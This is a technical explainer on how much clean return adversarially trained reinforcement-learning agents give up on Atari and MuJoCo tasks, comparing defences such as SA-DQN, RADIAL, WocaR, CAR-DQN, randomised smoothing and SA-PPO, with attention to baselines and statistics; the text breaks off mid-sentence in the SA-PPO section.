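# How much unperturbed return adversarially trained reinforcement learning agents lose

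## What the clean-return penalty is and how it is calculated

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, chooses an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, which is one game or one attempt at a task. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

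Policies trained this way can be brittle. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard agent on the Atari game Pong until it won every match 21 to 0. When they let an adversary shift each pixel by 1/255 of its brightness range, the agent lost every match 0 to 21.

Adversarial training addresses this by training the agent against an adversary, or with a loss computed from the changes an adversary could make, so that it learns to keep scoring under attack. The agent may then score lower than an ordinary agent when there is no adversary. This drop in return is the clean-return penalty. "Clean return" means the return with no adversary present, and "attacked return" means the return with one present.

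### Adversaries, budgets and tasks

An observation adversary changes what the agent observes but not the environment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPS noise, which changes a car's reading but not its position. An action adversary leaves the observations intact and alters or replaces the action the agent chose, as in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025). A dynamics adversary changes the environment by applying forces or altering physical parameters such as mass and friction. In the best-known method of this kind, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the adversary is a second learning agent whose reward is the negative of the first agent's.

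How hard the adversary may push matters a good deal. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the difficulty: the effects of an attack compound over an episode, so an aggressive adversary can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while a timid one teaches no robustness. Hence the perturbation budget, written ε. For observation adversaries Zhang and colleagues define it through the set of observations the adversary may show in place of the true one, s:

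B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε}

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so the adversary may alter every pixel or sensor reading at once, each by at most ε.

The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the observation, so equal values in Atari and MuJoCo are not directly comparable. In Atari work, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attack on Pong used ε = 1/255. In MuJoCo work, ε applies to normalised readings. For one of their algorithms, Zhang and colleagues (2020) divided each reading by its standard deviation under the undefended policy, so an ε of 0.075 on the Hopper task allows a shift of up to 7.5% of a standard deviation.

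The Atari tasks come from *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), a platform built around an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The agent sees the game screen, sends one of up to 18 joystick actions, and usually gets the change in score as its reward. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent drives the joints of a simulated body, such as the one-legged Hopper or the human-shaped Humanoid, mostly for reward that grows with forward movement. Its observations are lists of numbers, 11 for Hopper and 376 for Humanoid.

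### Why robustness can cost anything at all

Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a toy environment showing that a lower clean return can come from the task itself, not only from poor training. It has three states and two actions. Action 2 earns one point in the first state, action 1 earns one point in the other two, and the wrong action earns nothing. Points are discounted by 1% per step, so an agent that always acts correctly collects a discounted total of 100.

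If an adversary can show the agent any state in place of any other, it can fool the perfect policy at every step and reduce that policy's return from 100 to 0. A policy that ignores its observation and flips a coin gets 50 with or without the attack. Switching from the perfect policy to the coin flip therefore halves the clean return but prevents the attack from reducing it further.

In the same environment, a policy that always plays action 1 collects the full return of 100 if it starts in the second or third state, whatever the adversary does, and 0 if it starts in the first. Even with only three states, the penalty for robustness can range from none of the return to all of it, depending on where the agent starts. There is no general reason to expect the same penalty on every task.

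### The formula, and the choice of baseline

The penalty is the clean return given up, as a share of what an undefended agent gets:

penalty = (J_baseline − J_defended) / J_baseline

J is the clean return averaged over evaluation episodes, and the baseline is an agent trained with the same algorithm but no robustness method. A positive penalty means the defended agent scored lower than the baseline, and a negative one means it scored higher. Results tables list the two agents' clean returns under other names. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) and much of the earlier work use "natural reward", while *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* uses "nominal performance".

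The calculation is simple, but the choice of J_baseline can change the sign of the result. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained agents on HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo running task, using alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). Their most robust agent has a clean return of 6157 and uses a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations. The paper also lists two undefended agents. One has a feedforward network, which uses only the current observation, and scores 7117. The other has a recurrent network and scores 5609.

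- Against the feedforward baseline: (7117 − 6157) / 7117 = 13.5%, a penalty.
- Against the recurrent baseline: (5609 − 6157) / 5609 = −9.8%, a gain.

Both figures are correct, but they serve different purposes. Someone deciding whether to deploy the defended agent would compare it with the best ordinary agent available, which gives the 13.5% loss. Measuring the effect of adversarial training on a recurrent agent requires keeping the network the same, and that comparison shows no loss. The same paper reports a wider gap on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, where the defended agent has a 14% penalty against the best ordinary agent but a 38% gain over the undefended recurrent agent, which did badly there. On the four-legged Ant task, the penalty is about 6% against either baseline.

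The measured penalty also depends on how well the experimenters tuned the undefended baseline. On Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first ran undefended proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with settings from earlier work and got a return of only about 2000. They searched for better learning rates and raised it to 5271. Their best defended agent scored 6624, which is 26% above the tuned baseline. They report that defended agents did about as well under the old settings, so a comparison using those settings would have shown a gain of more than 200%, mostly because the baseline was badly trained.

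### Where percentages mislead

Dividing by the baseline's score measures the loss on a scale that starts at zero, but Pong returns run from −21 to 21. A match ends when one side has 21 points, and the return is the difference in score. One adversarially trained Pong agent in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper scored 10.1, compared with the baseline's 21.0. The formula gives a penalty of 52%, although the loss is only 26% of the 42-point range. An agent that draws level with its opponent would show a penalty of 100%, and one that loses every point would show 200%.

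Plain percentages distort comparisons between games most. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a road and the lowest possible score is zero. The same training method reduced the return there from 34.0 to 25.4, a penalty of 25%. The plain percentage penalty was twice as large in Pong as in Freeway, even though the loss was the same share of each game's score range.

Bellemare and colleagues had already warned that scores from different games are not directly comparable, and proposed rescaling each as (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum). Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) adapted the idea to comparisons with a baseline in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They divided the change in score by the distance from a random player's score to the human's or the baseline's, whichever was higher. With a random player at −20.7 in Pong, that also gives 26%. They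 included the human score so that an agent at 2% of human level would not count as twice as good as one at 1%. The reference scores used for this kind of scaling have barely changed since, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses the same values for Pong.

Running tasks such as HalfCheetah have no fixed maximum score, so the penalty has to be given as a plain percentage. This is probably less misleading on these tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that on Ant and HalfCheetah, an attack that brings the agent to a standstill leaves it with less than a tenth of its normal return, so zero is an acceptable floor.

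The formula fails on Reacher, a MuJoCo task in which a simulated arm must touch a target, because returns are negative, with zero as the ideal. In the 2020 paper, the undefended agent scores −4.37 and a defended one scores −5.38, which is worse, yet the formula gives a penalty of −23%, which would mean a gain. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline corrects the sign, but the size remains doubtful because a baseline close to zero inflates any percentage difference. A 23% penalty sounds far more serious than the defended agent's loss of 1.01 points is, given that the strongest attack took 23.5 points from the undefended agent.

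Some tasks cap the return an agent can get. On InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the maximum is 1000, and all five agents that Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared reached it in every clean episode. Under attack, their returns ranged from 39 to 1000. When the baseline already reaches the maximum, robust training cannot raise clean return, and a zero penalty on such an easy task is weak evidence that robust training would not lower clean return on other tasks. Pong has the same problem once the baseline wins every point.

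### Spread over episodes and spread over training runs

Most tables in this literature print results in the form 3167 ± 542, which is the return of the undefended feedforward agent on Hopper in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper. The 542 is the standard deviation over 50 episodes of one trained agent, so it measures how much that agent's return varies between episodes, not the uncertainty of the method.

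The uncertainty of the average is smaller than the standard deviation. The standard error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation and N is the number of measurements (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook). Here it is 542/√50, or about 77, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3010 to 3320 for this agent's true mean return.

The HalfCheetah agents pass this test easily. The standard error of the difference between the defended agent (6157 ± 852) and either baseline (each with a standard deviation of 98) is about 121 points. The 960-point loss is almost eight times that, and the 548-point gain is four and a half times. Chance variation between evaluation episodes therefore doesn't explain why one comparison shows a loss and the other a gain. The paper's appendix gives the fully trained defended agent a clean return of 6300 ± 261 and the same attacked return as the main results.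 The two clean returns look like separate evaluations of the same agent, and their 143-point gap is about what chance would produce. Using the appendix figure lowers the penalty from 13.5% to 11.5%.

A small standard error also doesn't guarantee that the mean is a sensible summary of the scores. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents per algorithm on each of five Atari games and played 100 games with each agent. One algorithm's mean score on Q\*bert was 2425, with a standard error of 54, but its agents' scores fell into two separate clusters, so scores near the mean were among the rarest.

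None of this covers what would happen if somebody trained the agent again. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single laboratory rat and an algorithm to the subspecies. Running one agent for fifty episodes is like sending one rat through a maze fifty times, which gives a precise measurement of that rat only. A new training run starts from different random weights and sees different data, so the result can differ a lot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), ten runs on HalfCheetah with identical settings were split into two groups of five, and the two groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

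The Hopper results show how spread across episodes and spread across training runs can point to different conclusions. In the 2020 paper, one defended agent scores 3704 ± 2 against the baseline's 3168 ± 542. This gain of 17%, or about seven standard errors, looks conclusive on episode spread alone. The paper also covers at least 15 training runs of each method, and its conclusion for Hopper from those runs is only that the defended agents show almost no drop. This weaker conclusion is the one that applies to the method, because the 17% compares only two agents.

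Treating each training run as one measurement gives the right kind of error bar, but the interval is wide when there are few runs. If returns on a Hopper-like task vary between runs with a standard deviation of 500, the usual 95% interval from three runs (Student's t, multiplier 4.303) is ±1242 points, or 39% of a baseline of 3167. With ten runs it is ±358, still 11% of the baseline. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), three to ten runs are the norm in the field.

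Even these intervals may be too narrow. Patterson and colleagues describe a task on which about one run in twenty fails badly. A sample of ten runs misses every such failure 60% of the time, and the resulting interval is both too high and too narrow. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) estimates that trustworthy intervals require 100 or more runs per algorithm and environment in its own comparison of algorithms over a set of environments. A 5% penalty calculated from one agent of each kind therefore describes only those two agents, and could easily change sign with another pair.

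## Defences against altered observations in Atari games

Most work on this problem in Atari starts from the deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes the screen as input and outputs a Q-value for each action, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. It stores the screen s, the action a, the reward r and the next screen s′ at each step. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The difference between the target and Q(s, a) is the Bellman error.

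An adversary that alters pixels does damage when it changes which action has the highest Q-value. The defences below are designed to prevent this for every screen within ε of the true one. The results come mostly from Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner.

### Training on attacked frames

In 2017, Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir tried the most direct defence, attacking some of the frames during training so that the DQN learns from the results. Zhang and colleagues repeated this in 2020, attacking half the frames at ε = 1/255. Their agents had the 52% penalty on Pong and the 25% penalty on Freeway cited earlier. On BankHeist without an attack, the agent scored 1126, compared with 1308 for an ordinary DQN, a penalty of 13.9%. On RoadRunner it scored 22,944, compared with between 41,492 and 45,527 for ordinary DQN agents in later papers, a penalty of nearly half.

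The training gave the agents almost no protection. Under a ten-step attack with the same budget, they scored −21 on Pong, 0 on Freeway, 9 on BankHeist and 14 on RoadRunner, no better than undefended agents. Behzadan and Munir's own Pong agent reached −5 under attack. They had found that agents struggle to adapt to attacks during training. A likely reason is that a DQN learns from its own play, and an agent attacked on half its frames plays badly, so it records few situations in which it could score points.

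Marc Fischer and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by using two networks. One learns Q-values as usual, and the other learns to imitate its choices robustly. Zhang and colleagues quote clean returns for this method of 19.7 on Pong, 32.9 on Freeway, 239 on BankHeist and 12,107 on RoadRunner. The BankHeist score is 82% below that of Zhang's ordinary agent, but Fischer's group trained its agents separately, so some of that gap may come from a weaker starting point.

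### SA-DQN

State-adversarial DQN, or SA-DQN, is the method Zhang and colleagues proposed instead. It adds a robustness regulariser to the ordinary loss. Let a\* be the action with the highest Q-value on the true screen s. The regulariser is

R(θ) = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

where θ stands for the network's weights, B(s) is the set of screens the adversary may show, and c is a small positive number. The square bracket measures how far some other action can get ahead of a\* on the worst allowed screen. Suppose a\* has a Q-value of 5.0 on the true screen and the runner-up has 4.2, but an altered screen turns these into 4.5 and 4.7. The bracket is then +0.2, and training pushes it down. Once a\* leads by at least c even on the worst screen, the term stops changing and has no further effect. This shape is called a hinge. The full loss is the ordinary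 one plus κR, with κ between 0.005 and 0.02.

The hard part is finding the worst screen. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from the true screen and takes small steps in the direction that most favours a wrong action, always staying within ε. It may not find the worst screen, so it can underestimate the danger. A convex relaxation instead computes an upper bound on how far any allowed change could move the Q-values, and training shrinks that bound. The bound covers every allowed change, but it is usually loose, so the network also loses performance by guarding against threats that no real screen could produce.

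In the 2020 results, both versions kept the Pong score at 21.0. On Freeway, the PGD version scored 33.9, a penalty of 0.3%, and the convex version scored 30.0, a penalty of 11.8%. On BankHeist, the penalties were 4.8% and 5.6% respectively. Under attack, however, the convex agents kept essentially all of their clean return in all four games, while the PGD agent fell to 23.7 on Freeway and from 34,032 to 20,402 on RoadRunner.

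In RoadRunner, the order of the solvers is reversed on clean return too. The convex agent scored 44,638, which is between 2% below and 8% above the ordinary agents in later papers, while the PGD agent's loss is 18% to 25%. The convex agent's loss of clean return is therefore not a fixed effect of using loose bounds.

### RADIAL and WocaR

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attribute part of SA-DQN's loss of unperturbed return to the margin c, which they describe as a fixed requirement that the best action's Q-value exceed the others by 1. Often two actions differ by much less than that, because the agent could take either and recover a moment later. To meet the requirement, the network has to raise one Q-value and lower the other, which makes both wrong. In one Freeway episode, they found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated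 its Q-values.

Their own method, RADIAL, scales the requirement to the size of the mistake. It bounds each action's Q-value from above and below over all allowed screens, then punishes overlap between the bounds:

L = κ L_ordinary + (1 − κ) E[ Σ_y Q_diff(y) · max(0, Q_upper(y) − Q_lower(a) + ½ Q_diff(y)) ]

Here a is the action the agent took, y is any alternative, and Q_diff(y) is how much worse y is than a on the true screen, or zero if it is no worse. Suppose the Q-values are 5.0 for a and 4.0 for y, and the adversary can move each by 0.3. The upper bound for y is then 4.3 and the lower bound for a is 4.7, so the bounds don't overlap, but the gap of 0.4 is less than the required 0.5 and the loss is 0.1. If y were only 0.01 worse than a, Q_diff would make the loss almost zero however much the bounds overlapped.

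In the RADIAL paper's own tests with κ = 0.8, RADIAL lost 2.1% of its unperturbed return on Freeway relative to the baseline, gained 1.8% on BankHeist and 2.5% on RoadRunner, and matched the baseline on Pong. RADIAL works with interval bound propagation, the bounding method that needs the least computation, which tracks a lower and an upper value for every unit through the network. But SA-DQN trained with those bounds scored zero on BankHeist even without an adversary.

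The small penalties usually quoted for RADIAL are for the version that worked best, and other versions sometimes lost much more. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the factor of ½ without tuning it, then tried others. At ¾, clean return fell by 32% to 896 on BankHeist and by 89% to 4,870 on RoadRunner, and each agent's score was exactly the same at every attack strength. An agent that ignores the screen would behave this way, much like the coin-flipping policy in the three-state example. At ¼, the BankHeist agent was fine, but the RoadRunner agent lost 53%. They also tried a second loss function, an upper bound on the ordinary loss under attack, which reduced clean return by 36% on Freeway and again gave the same score at every attack strength.

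WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, looks further ahead. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, point out that stable actions aren't enough if the agent's route home passes close to a bomb, where even a very small deviation can be fatal. They train a second network to estimate the return under the worst attack, using the target

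r + γ min Q_worst(s′, a′), with a′ limited to actions the adversary could trick the agent into

Alongside the ordinary value estimate, the agent learns a worst-case estimate whose target uses the worst next action the adversary can induce instead of the best available one. Convex relaxation identifies which actions the adversary can induce, so the method doesn't require training an attacker. The agent then favours actions that score well on both estimates. The loss also keeps a regulariser like SA-DQN's, weighted towards screens where the choice of action matters most, such as those in Pong when the ball is close to the paddle.

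On BankHeist, Liang and colleagues report an unperturbed return of 1220 for WocaR, 6.7% below the 1308 they report for an ordinary DQN. They list RADIAL at 1178, 9.9% below the DQN, although Oikarinen and colleagues had measured RADIAL at 1349.5 on the same game.

### CAR-DQN

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who propose the newest of these defences, argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that robust agents need not lose any unperturbed return. They consider only alterations that leave the best action unchanged, and prove that under this restriction the best ordinary policy is also the best policy under attack. This doesn't contradict the three-state example, in which the adversary could pass off any state as any other. The restriction seems reasonable in Atari at ε = 1/255, since a change that faint doesn't alter where the ball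 appears on the screen.

If the perfect policy is already robust, ordinary training must be missing it somehow. Li and colleagues locate the fault in averaging. A DQN keeps the Bellman error small on average, which still allows large errors on screens that lie very close to ones it has learned well, and an adversary can look for exactly those. Their method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), therefore targets the largest error instead of the average:

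L = Σᵢ αᵢ · max over ŝ ∈ B(sᵢ) of | rᵢ + γ max Q(sᵢ′, a′) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ) |

The target is computed from true screens, as usual, and only the estimate has to stay accurate on altered ones. The weights αᵢ are larger for records with larger errors, and a setting λ controls how much larger. There is no separate robustness term to trade off against performance.

The proof is about a perfect policy, though, and is little help in predicting how well a network performs after a few million training steps. The loss matches the theory most closely at λ = 0, where it uses only the worst record in each batch. An agent trained this way scored 25,160 on RoadRunner, 43% below the 43,795 scored by a DQN trained on average error in the same set of experiments. The score was 49,500 at λ = 1 and 40,890 with all records weighted equally.

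### The 2025 comparison

Li and colleagues evaluated all four methods over 50 episodes per game, using agents trained at ε = 1/255. The table gives the agents' clean returns, with the penalty relative to the ordinary DQN in brackets. A negative penalty is a gain.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | 33.9 | 1317.2 | 41,492 |
| SA-DQN, PGD | 21.0 (0%) | 33.6 (0.9%) | 1248.8 (5.2%) | 33,380 (19.6%) |
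| CAR-DQN, PGD | 21.0 (0%) | 34.0 (−0.3%) | 1307.0 (0.8%) | 49,700 (−19.8%) |
| SA-DQN, convex | 21.0 (0%) | 30.0 (11.5%) | 1236.0 (6.2%) | 46,372 (−11.8%) |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 (0%) | 33.1 (2.4%) | 1341.8 (−1.9%) | 46,224 (−11.4%) |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 (0%) | 30.8 (9.1%) | 1315.0 (0.2%) | 43,686 (−5.3%) |
| CAR-DQN, convex | 21.0 (0%) | 33.2 (2.1%) | 1349.6 (−2.5%) | 49,398 (−19.1%) |

Excluding Pong, where every agent has the maximum score, unperturbed return fell in ten cases and rose in eight, and the median change was a loss of about half a percent. The robustness gained is substantial by comparison. At ε = 1/255, the PGD attack reduced the ordinary agent's scores in the four games to −21, 0, 22 and 0, while the convex version of CAR-DQN lost almost nothing.

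Five of the eight gains are on RoadRunner, and the other three are 2.5% or less. This is partly because Freeway seems to have the same ceiling problem as Pong, with no agent in any of these papers averaging more than 34.0. BankHeist and RoadRunner are the games where agents have room to improve on the baseline, so a weak baseline would also show there.

The choice of games is also narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues say earlier researchers probably picked these four because they are easy for Q-learning agents, and the 2025 comparison still uses them. A near-zero penalty on these easy games is weak evidence about the penalty on harder ones, where a network may have less capacity to spare for robustness.

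### Do the RoadRunner gains hold up?

The 2025 table does not show how much scores vary between episodes, but Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 7,367 for their convex agent on RoadRunner. If that is typical, the difference between two 50-episode averages has a standard error of about 1,470 points.

CAR-DQN's gains of 8,208 and 7,906 points are more than five standard errors. The gains of RADIAL and the convex SA-DQN are a little over three standard errors, and WocaR's gain of 2,194 points is one and a half. WocaR also scored 1,950 points more under attack than without it, so a difference of that size can easily occur by chance. The loss for SA-DQN with PGD is as statistically reliable as CAR-DQN's gains.

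The baseline is less certain. Li and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues both tested the ordinary agent that Zhang's group had released, and Oikarinen's group measured its return on RoadRunner at 43,390. Against that figure, the gains shrink to about 14% for CAR-DQN, about 7% for RADIAL and the convex SA-DQN, and less than 1% for WocaR. Liang and colleagues list an ordinary DQN at 45,527, against which CAR-DQN still gains about 9%, RADIAL and the convex SA-DQN gain less than 2%, and WocaR loses 4%.

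Li and colleagues also trained CAR-DQN from five random seeds. Its clean learning curves stayed above those of the other defences, so its high scores are probably not due to a single lucky run. But the ordinary agent was trained only once, and every penalty in the table depends on that run.

Raw scores also differ from what the agents were trained to maximise. Zhang's and Oikarinen's groups clipped each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so an event worth a thousand points counted the same as one worth a hundred. Two agents that do equally well on the clipped objective can have quite different raw scores, which may explain some of the RoadRunner differences.

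### Unequal training

Even a gain that survives these checks may have nothing to do with robustness, because the baseline may not have finished improving. Zhang and colleagues trained their ordinary DQN for 6 million steps. They warn that their clean returns may be lower because most DQN papers train for 20 million frames. On BankHeist, their agent couldn't reliably converge in that time until they cut its learning rate.

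Zhang's SA-DQN agents trained for 6 million steps, as the ordinary agent did, so that comparison is fair on training length. The steps were split into three phases: 1.5 million without the regulariser, 4 million while ε rose to its target and half a million at full strength. RADIAL started from the released ordinary agent and trained it for another 4.5 million steps with its own loss, which gave it 75% more training than the baseline it was compared with. RADIAL's researchers also searched for new learning rates and batch sizes. CAR-DQN starts from the same agent and also adds 4.5 million steps.

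It is unclear how long the other two agents in the 2025 table were trained. Li and colleagues state that all the defended agents had the extra 4.5 million steps, but also that they used the officially released SA-DQN networks, which according to Zhang had 6 million steps in total. They trained WocaR themselves, so it presumably got the longer schedule.

| Agent in the 2025 table | Total training steps |
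|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 6 million |
| SA-DQN | 6 million by Zhang's account, 10.5 million by Li's |
| RADIAL-DQN | 10.5 million |
| WocaR-DQN | 10.5 million by Li's account |
| CAR-DQN | 10.5 million |

The two extremes on RoadRunner fit this explanation fairly well. SA-DQN with PGD has the largest penalty, 19.6%, and CAR-DQN with PGD has the largest gain, 19.8%. Li and colleagues gave the second agent the same solver and hyperparameters as the first. The agents differ in their loss function and, if the released network is the one Zhang describes, by 4.5 million training steps. The convex SA-DQN agent fits less well because it gained 11.8% with no extra training, though most of that gain disappears when measured against the higher baseline figures.

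The obvious control is an ordinary DQN trained for the extra 4.5 million steps without any defence. Li and colleagues report a DQN trained on average error, to show that average error isn't enough, but it doesn't seem to have had the extra training. Its BankHeist result, 1325.5 ± 5.7, is identical to the figure Oikarinen and colleagues published for the released 6-million-step agent, so it looks like the same network. If it did have the extra steps, CAR-DQN's 13% advantage over its RoadRunner score of 43,795 would be better evidence of a real gain than anything in the main table.

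Some results outside Atari show losses rather than gains. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the PPO version of RADIAL on three ProcGen games, which generate levels automatically, so an agent can face levels it has never seen. They trained defended and ordinary agents for the same 25 million steps. When agents always took the likeliest action, the penalties on the training levels were 7% on Fruitbot, 14% on CoinRun and 24% on Jumper. On new levels, the penalty disappeared on Fruitbot and CoinRun and fell to 9% on Jumper. When agents sampled their actions instead, all six comparisons showed a penalty, from 5% to 14%.

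RADIAL and its baseline had equal training on ProcGen, and the gains seen on Atari don't appear there. This can't prove that training length caused the Atari gains, because the ProcGen tests also used a different algorithm, network and games. Liang and colleagues' BankHeist results also suggest that training length matters. They state that all the agents they compared had 6 million frames, and all three defended agents in their table score below the ordinary one. The difference between RADIAL's score in their table and in the RADIAL paper could also come from the software around the game, since Li and colleagues note that the official WocaR code sets up the environment differently.

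Freeway is probably a better guide than RoadRunner to how much unperturbed return these defences lose on Atari, since the gains on RoadRunner are best treated as unexplained. The baseline agent on Freeway has little left to learn, which removes most of the advantage of extra training. The defences reduce unperturbed return on Freeway by between about zero and 12%, depending on the method.

### Randomised smoothing

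A different line of work adds noise on purpose. In randomised smoothing the agent makes many copies of the screen, adds independent random noise to each, and chooses its action from the combined results. An adversary's small change then has little influence compared with the noise. The method also gives a guarantee. If each copy votes for one action, and the top two actions get vote shares p₁ and p₂, the choice can't change as long as the total alteration stays below

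R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R limits the alteration's Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. With σ = 0.1 and votes split 90 to 10, R is about 0.13. On a screen of 84 × 84 pixels, moving every pixel by 1/255 already has length 0.33, so a guarantee of this size wouldn't cover the attack that the other defences train for. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the screen harder to read.

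Earlier smoothed agents lost much of their unperturbed return. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, attribute this to adding the smoothing noise only at test time. Networks trained on clean screens misread noisy ones, whether or not an adversary was present. With scores scaled so that an ordinary DQN averages 1.000 over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, the same agent with noise scored 0.424, a loss of 58%. Robust training beforehand didn't help. RADIAL fell from 0.926 to 0.310, SA-DQN from 0.949 to 0.345 and WocaR from 0.865 to 0.253. These agents had learned to resist shifts of 1/255 per pixel, which evidently didn't prepare them for heavy noise.

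Sun and colleagues' method, S-DQN, puts a denoiser network in front of an already trained DQN and trains only the denoiser. The training loss combines the pixel-by-pixel difference between the denoised screen and the original with the DQN's Bellman error on the denoised screen. The Bellman error trains the denoiser to preserve details that matter for choosing an action, even if they are only a few pixels wide.

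The clean average rose from 0.424 to 0.989, which leaves a penalty of 1.1%. Under PGD attacks adapted to smoothed agents, S-DQN kept 0.818 at ε = 0.01, about two and a half times the usual budget, and 0.377 at ε = 0.05. A version built on RADIAL was the most robust of the smoothed agents and kept 0.735 at ε = 0.05, but its clean average was 0.929, a penalty of 7%. This is the usual trade-off between robustness and clean return.

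The size of the RoadRunner gains also depends on the ordinary DQN used for comparison. Sun and colleagues report raw clean returns for S-DQN of 20.4 on Pong, 34.0 on Freeway and 47,480 on RoadRunner. For those to average 0.989 on their scale, their ordinary DQN must have scored about 48,400 on RoadRunner, some 7,000 points more than the baseline in the 2025 table. Against that score, CAR-DQN's 49,700 would be a gain of less than 3%.

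## Defences against altered observations in MuJoCo tasks

At each step, a MuJoCo agent sets a force for every joint (three on Hopper, eight on Ant) rather than picking from a short list of actions. An adversary therefore cannot switch the agent from one discrete action to another, but it can make the forces slightly wrong at every step until the body slows down or falls.

Most defences for these tasks build on PPO. Its policy network turns an observation into a mean action, and during training the agent adds random noise to that mean to explore. After each batch of episodes, PPO makes the actions that did better than expected more likely, and it clips the update so the policy stays close to the one that collected the data. A second network, the critic, provides the expectation by estimating V(s), the discounted reward still to come from state s. Other results use deep deterministic policy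 gradient (DDPG), whose critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. DDPG also stores and reuses its experience, while PPO discards each batch after the update.

### Training under a critic-based attack

In 2018, Anay Pattanaik and colleagues turned the agent's own critic against it. The attacker starts at the true observation s and repeats the step

ŝ ← ŝ − η · ∇ŝ Q(s, π(ŝ))

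while keeping ŝ within ε of s. Here π(ŝ) is the action the agent takes when it sees ŝ, and η is a step size. The attacker is looking for the observation that provokes the worst action for the true state.

PPO has no Q-function, so in 2020 Zhang and colleagues instead had the attacker minimise V(ŝ), the estimated value of the altered observation. They point out that this is a poor substitute. The attack finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, such as a body about to topple, but the agent's reaction to it may do no harm in the real situation. Against a fully trained Walker2d agent, the attack lowered the return only from 4620 to 4589.

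Training agents under the same attack still ruined their performance. The table gives clean returns from the 2020 paper, with the loss in brackets. The last two rows show results for the defence that Zhang's group proposed instead.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended PPO | 3168 | 4620 | 5271 |
| PPO, half of steps attacked | 174 (94.5%) | −11 (100.2%) | 234 (95.6%) |
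| PPO, all steps attacked | 6 (99.8%) | −113 (102.4%) | 141 (97.3%) |
| SA-PPO, SGLD | 3523 (−11.2%) | 4912 (−6.3%) | 6624 (−25.7%) |
| SA-PPO, convex | 3704 (−16.9%) | 4487 (2.9%) | 6401 (−21.4%) |

A Walker2d agent that scores −11 has not learned to walk. These agents were also no more robust, because an agent that can't move earns no return that an attack could reduce.

DDPG fared much better. With half the steps attacked, it lost 18.4% of its clean return on Hopper and 2.8% on Walker2d, and gained 2.4% on Ant. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main results table doesn't show the loss on Hopper because its row for the half-attacked agent repeats the undefended agent's clean returns, apparently through a copying error.

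### SA-PPO

SA-PPO leaves the training episodes alone and adds a robustness regulariser to the loss. Zhang and colleagues derive it from a bound on how much an adversary can take from a fixed policy. Let V(s) be the policy's expected discounted reward from state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) the same quantity under the worst attack. Then

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ ∈ B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

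α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

D_TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that shifts to different actions when the agent sees ŝ instead of s. It is 0 if the agent would behave identically and 1 if the two sets of likely actions don't overlap. R_max is the largest reward, in absolute value, from one step.

The bound guarantees very little. At γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 × R_max, but a policy whose rewards lie between zero and R_max can lose at most 100 × R_max. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless every allowed alteration shifts less than about 0.5% of the policy's action probability. It is useful mainly for showing that training should aim for a policy that acts nearly the same on all observations within ε of each other.

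The bound also covers only the gap between clean and attacked return. A policy that ignores its observations, like the coin flip in the three-state example, has no gap, however badly it scores. The theory therefore doesn't protect clean return, which depends on the ordinary PPO objective and the weight of the regulariser relative to it.

Total variation distance is awkward to compute, so Zhang's group replaced it with a larger quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has a simple form when the exploration noise is Gaussian. The regulariser becomes

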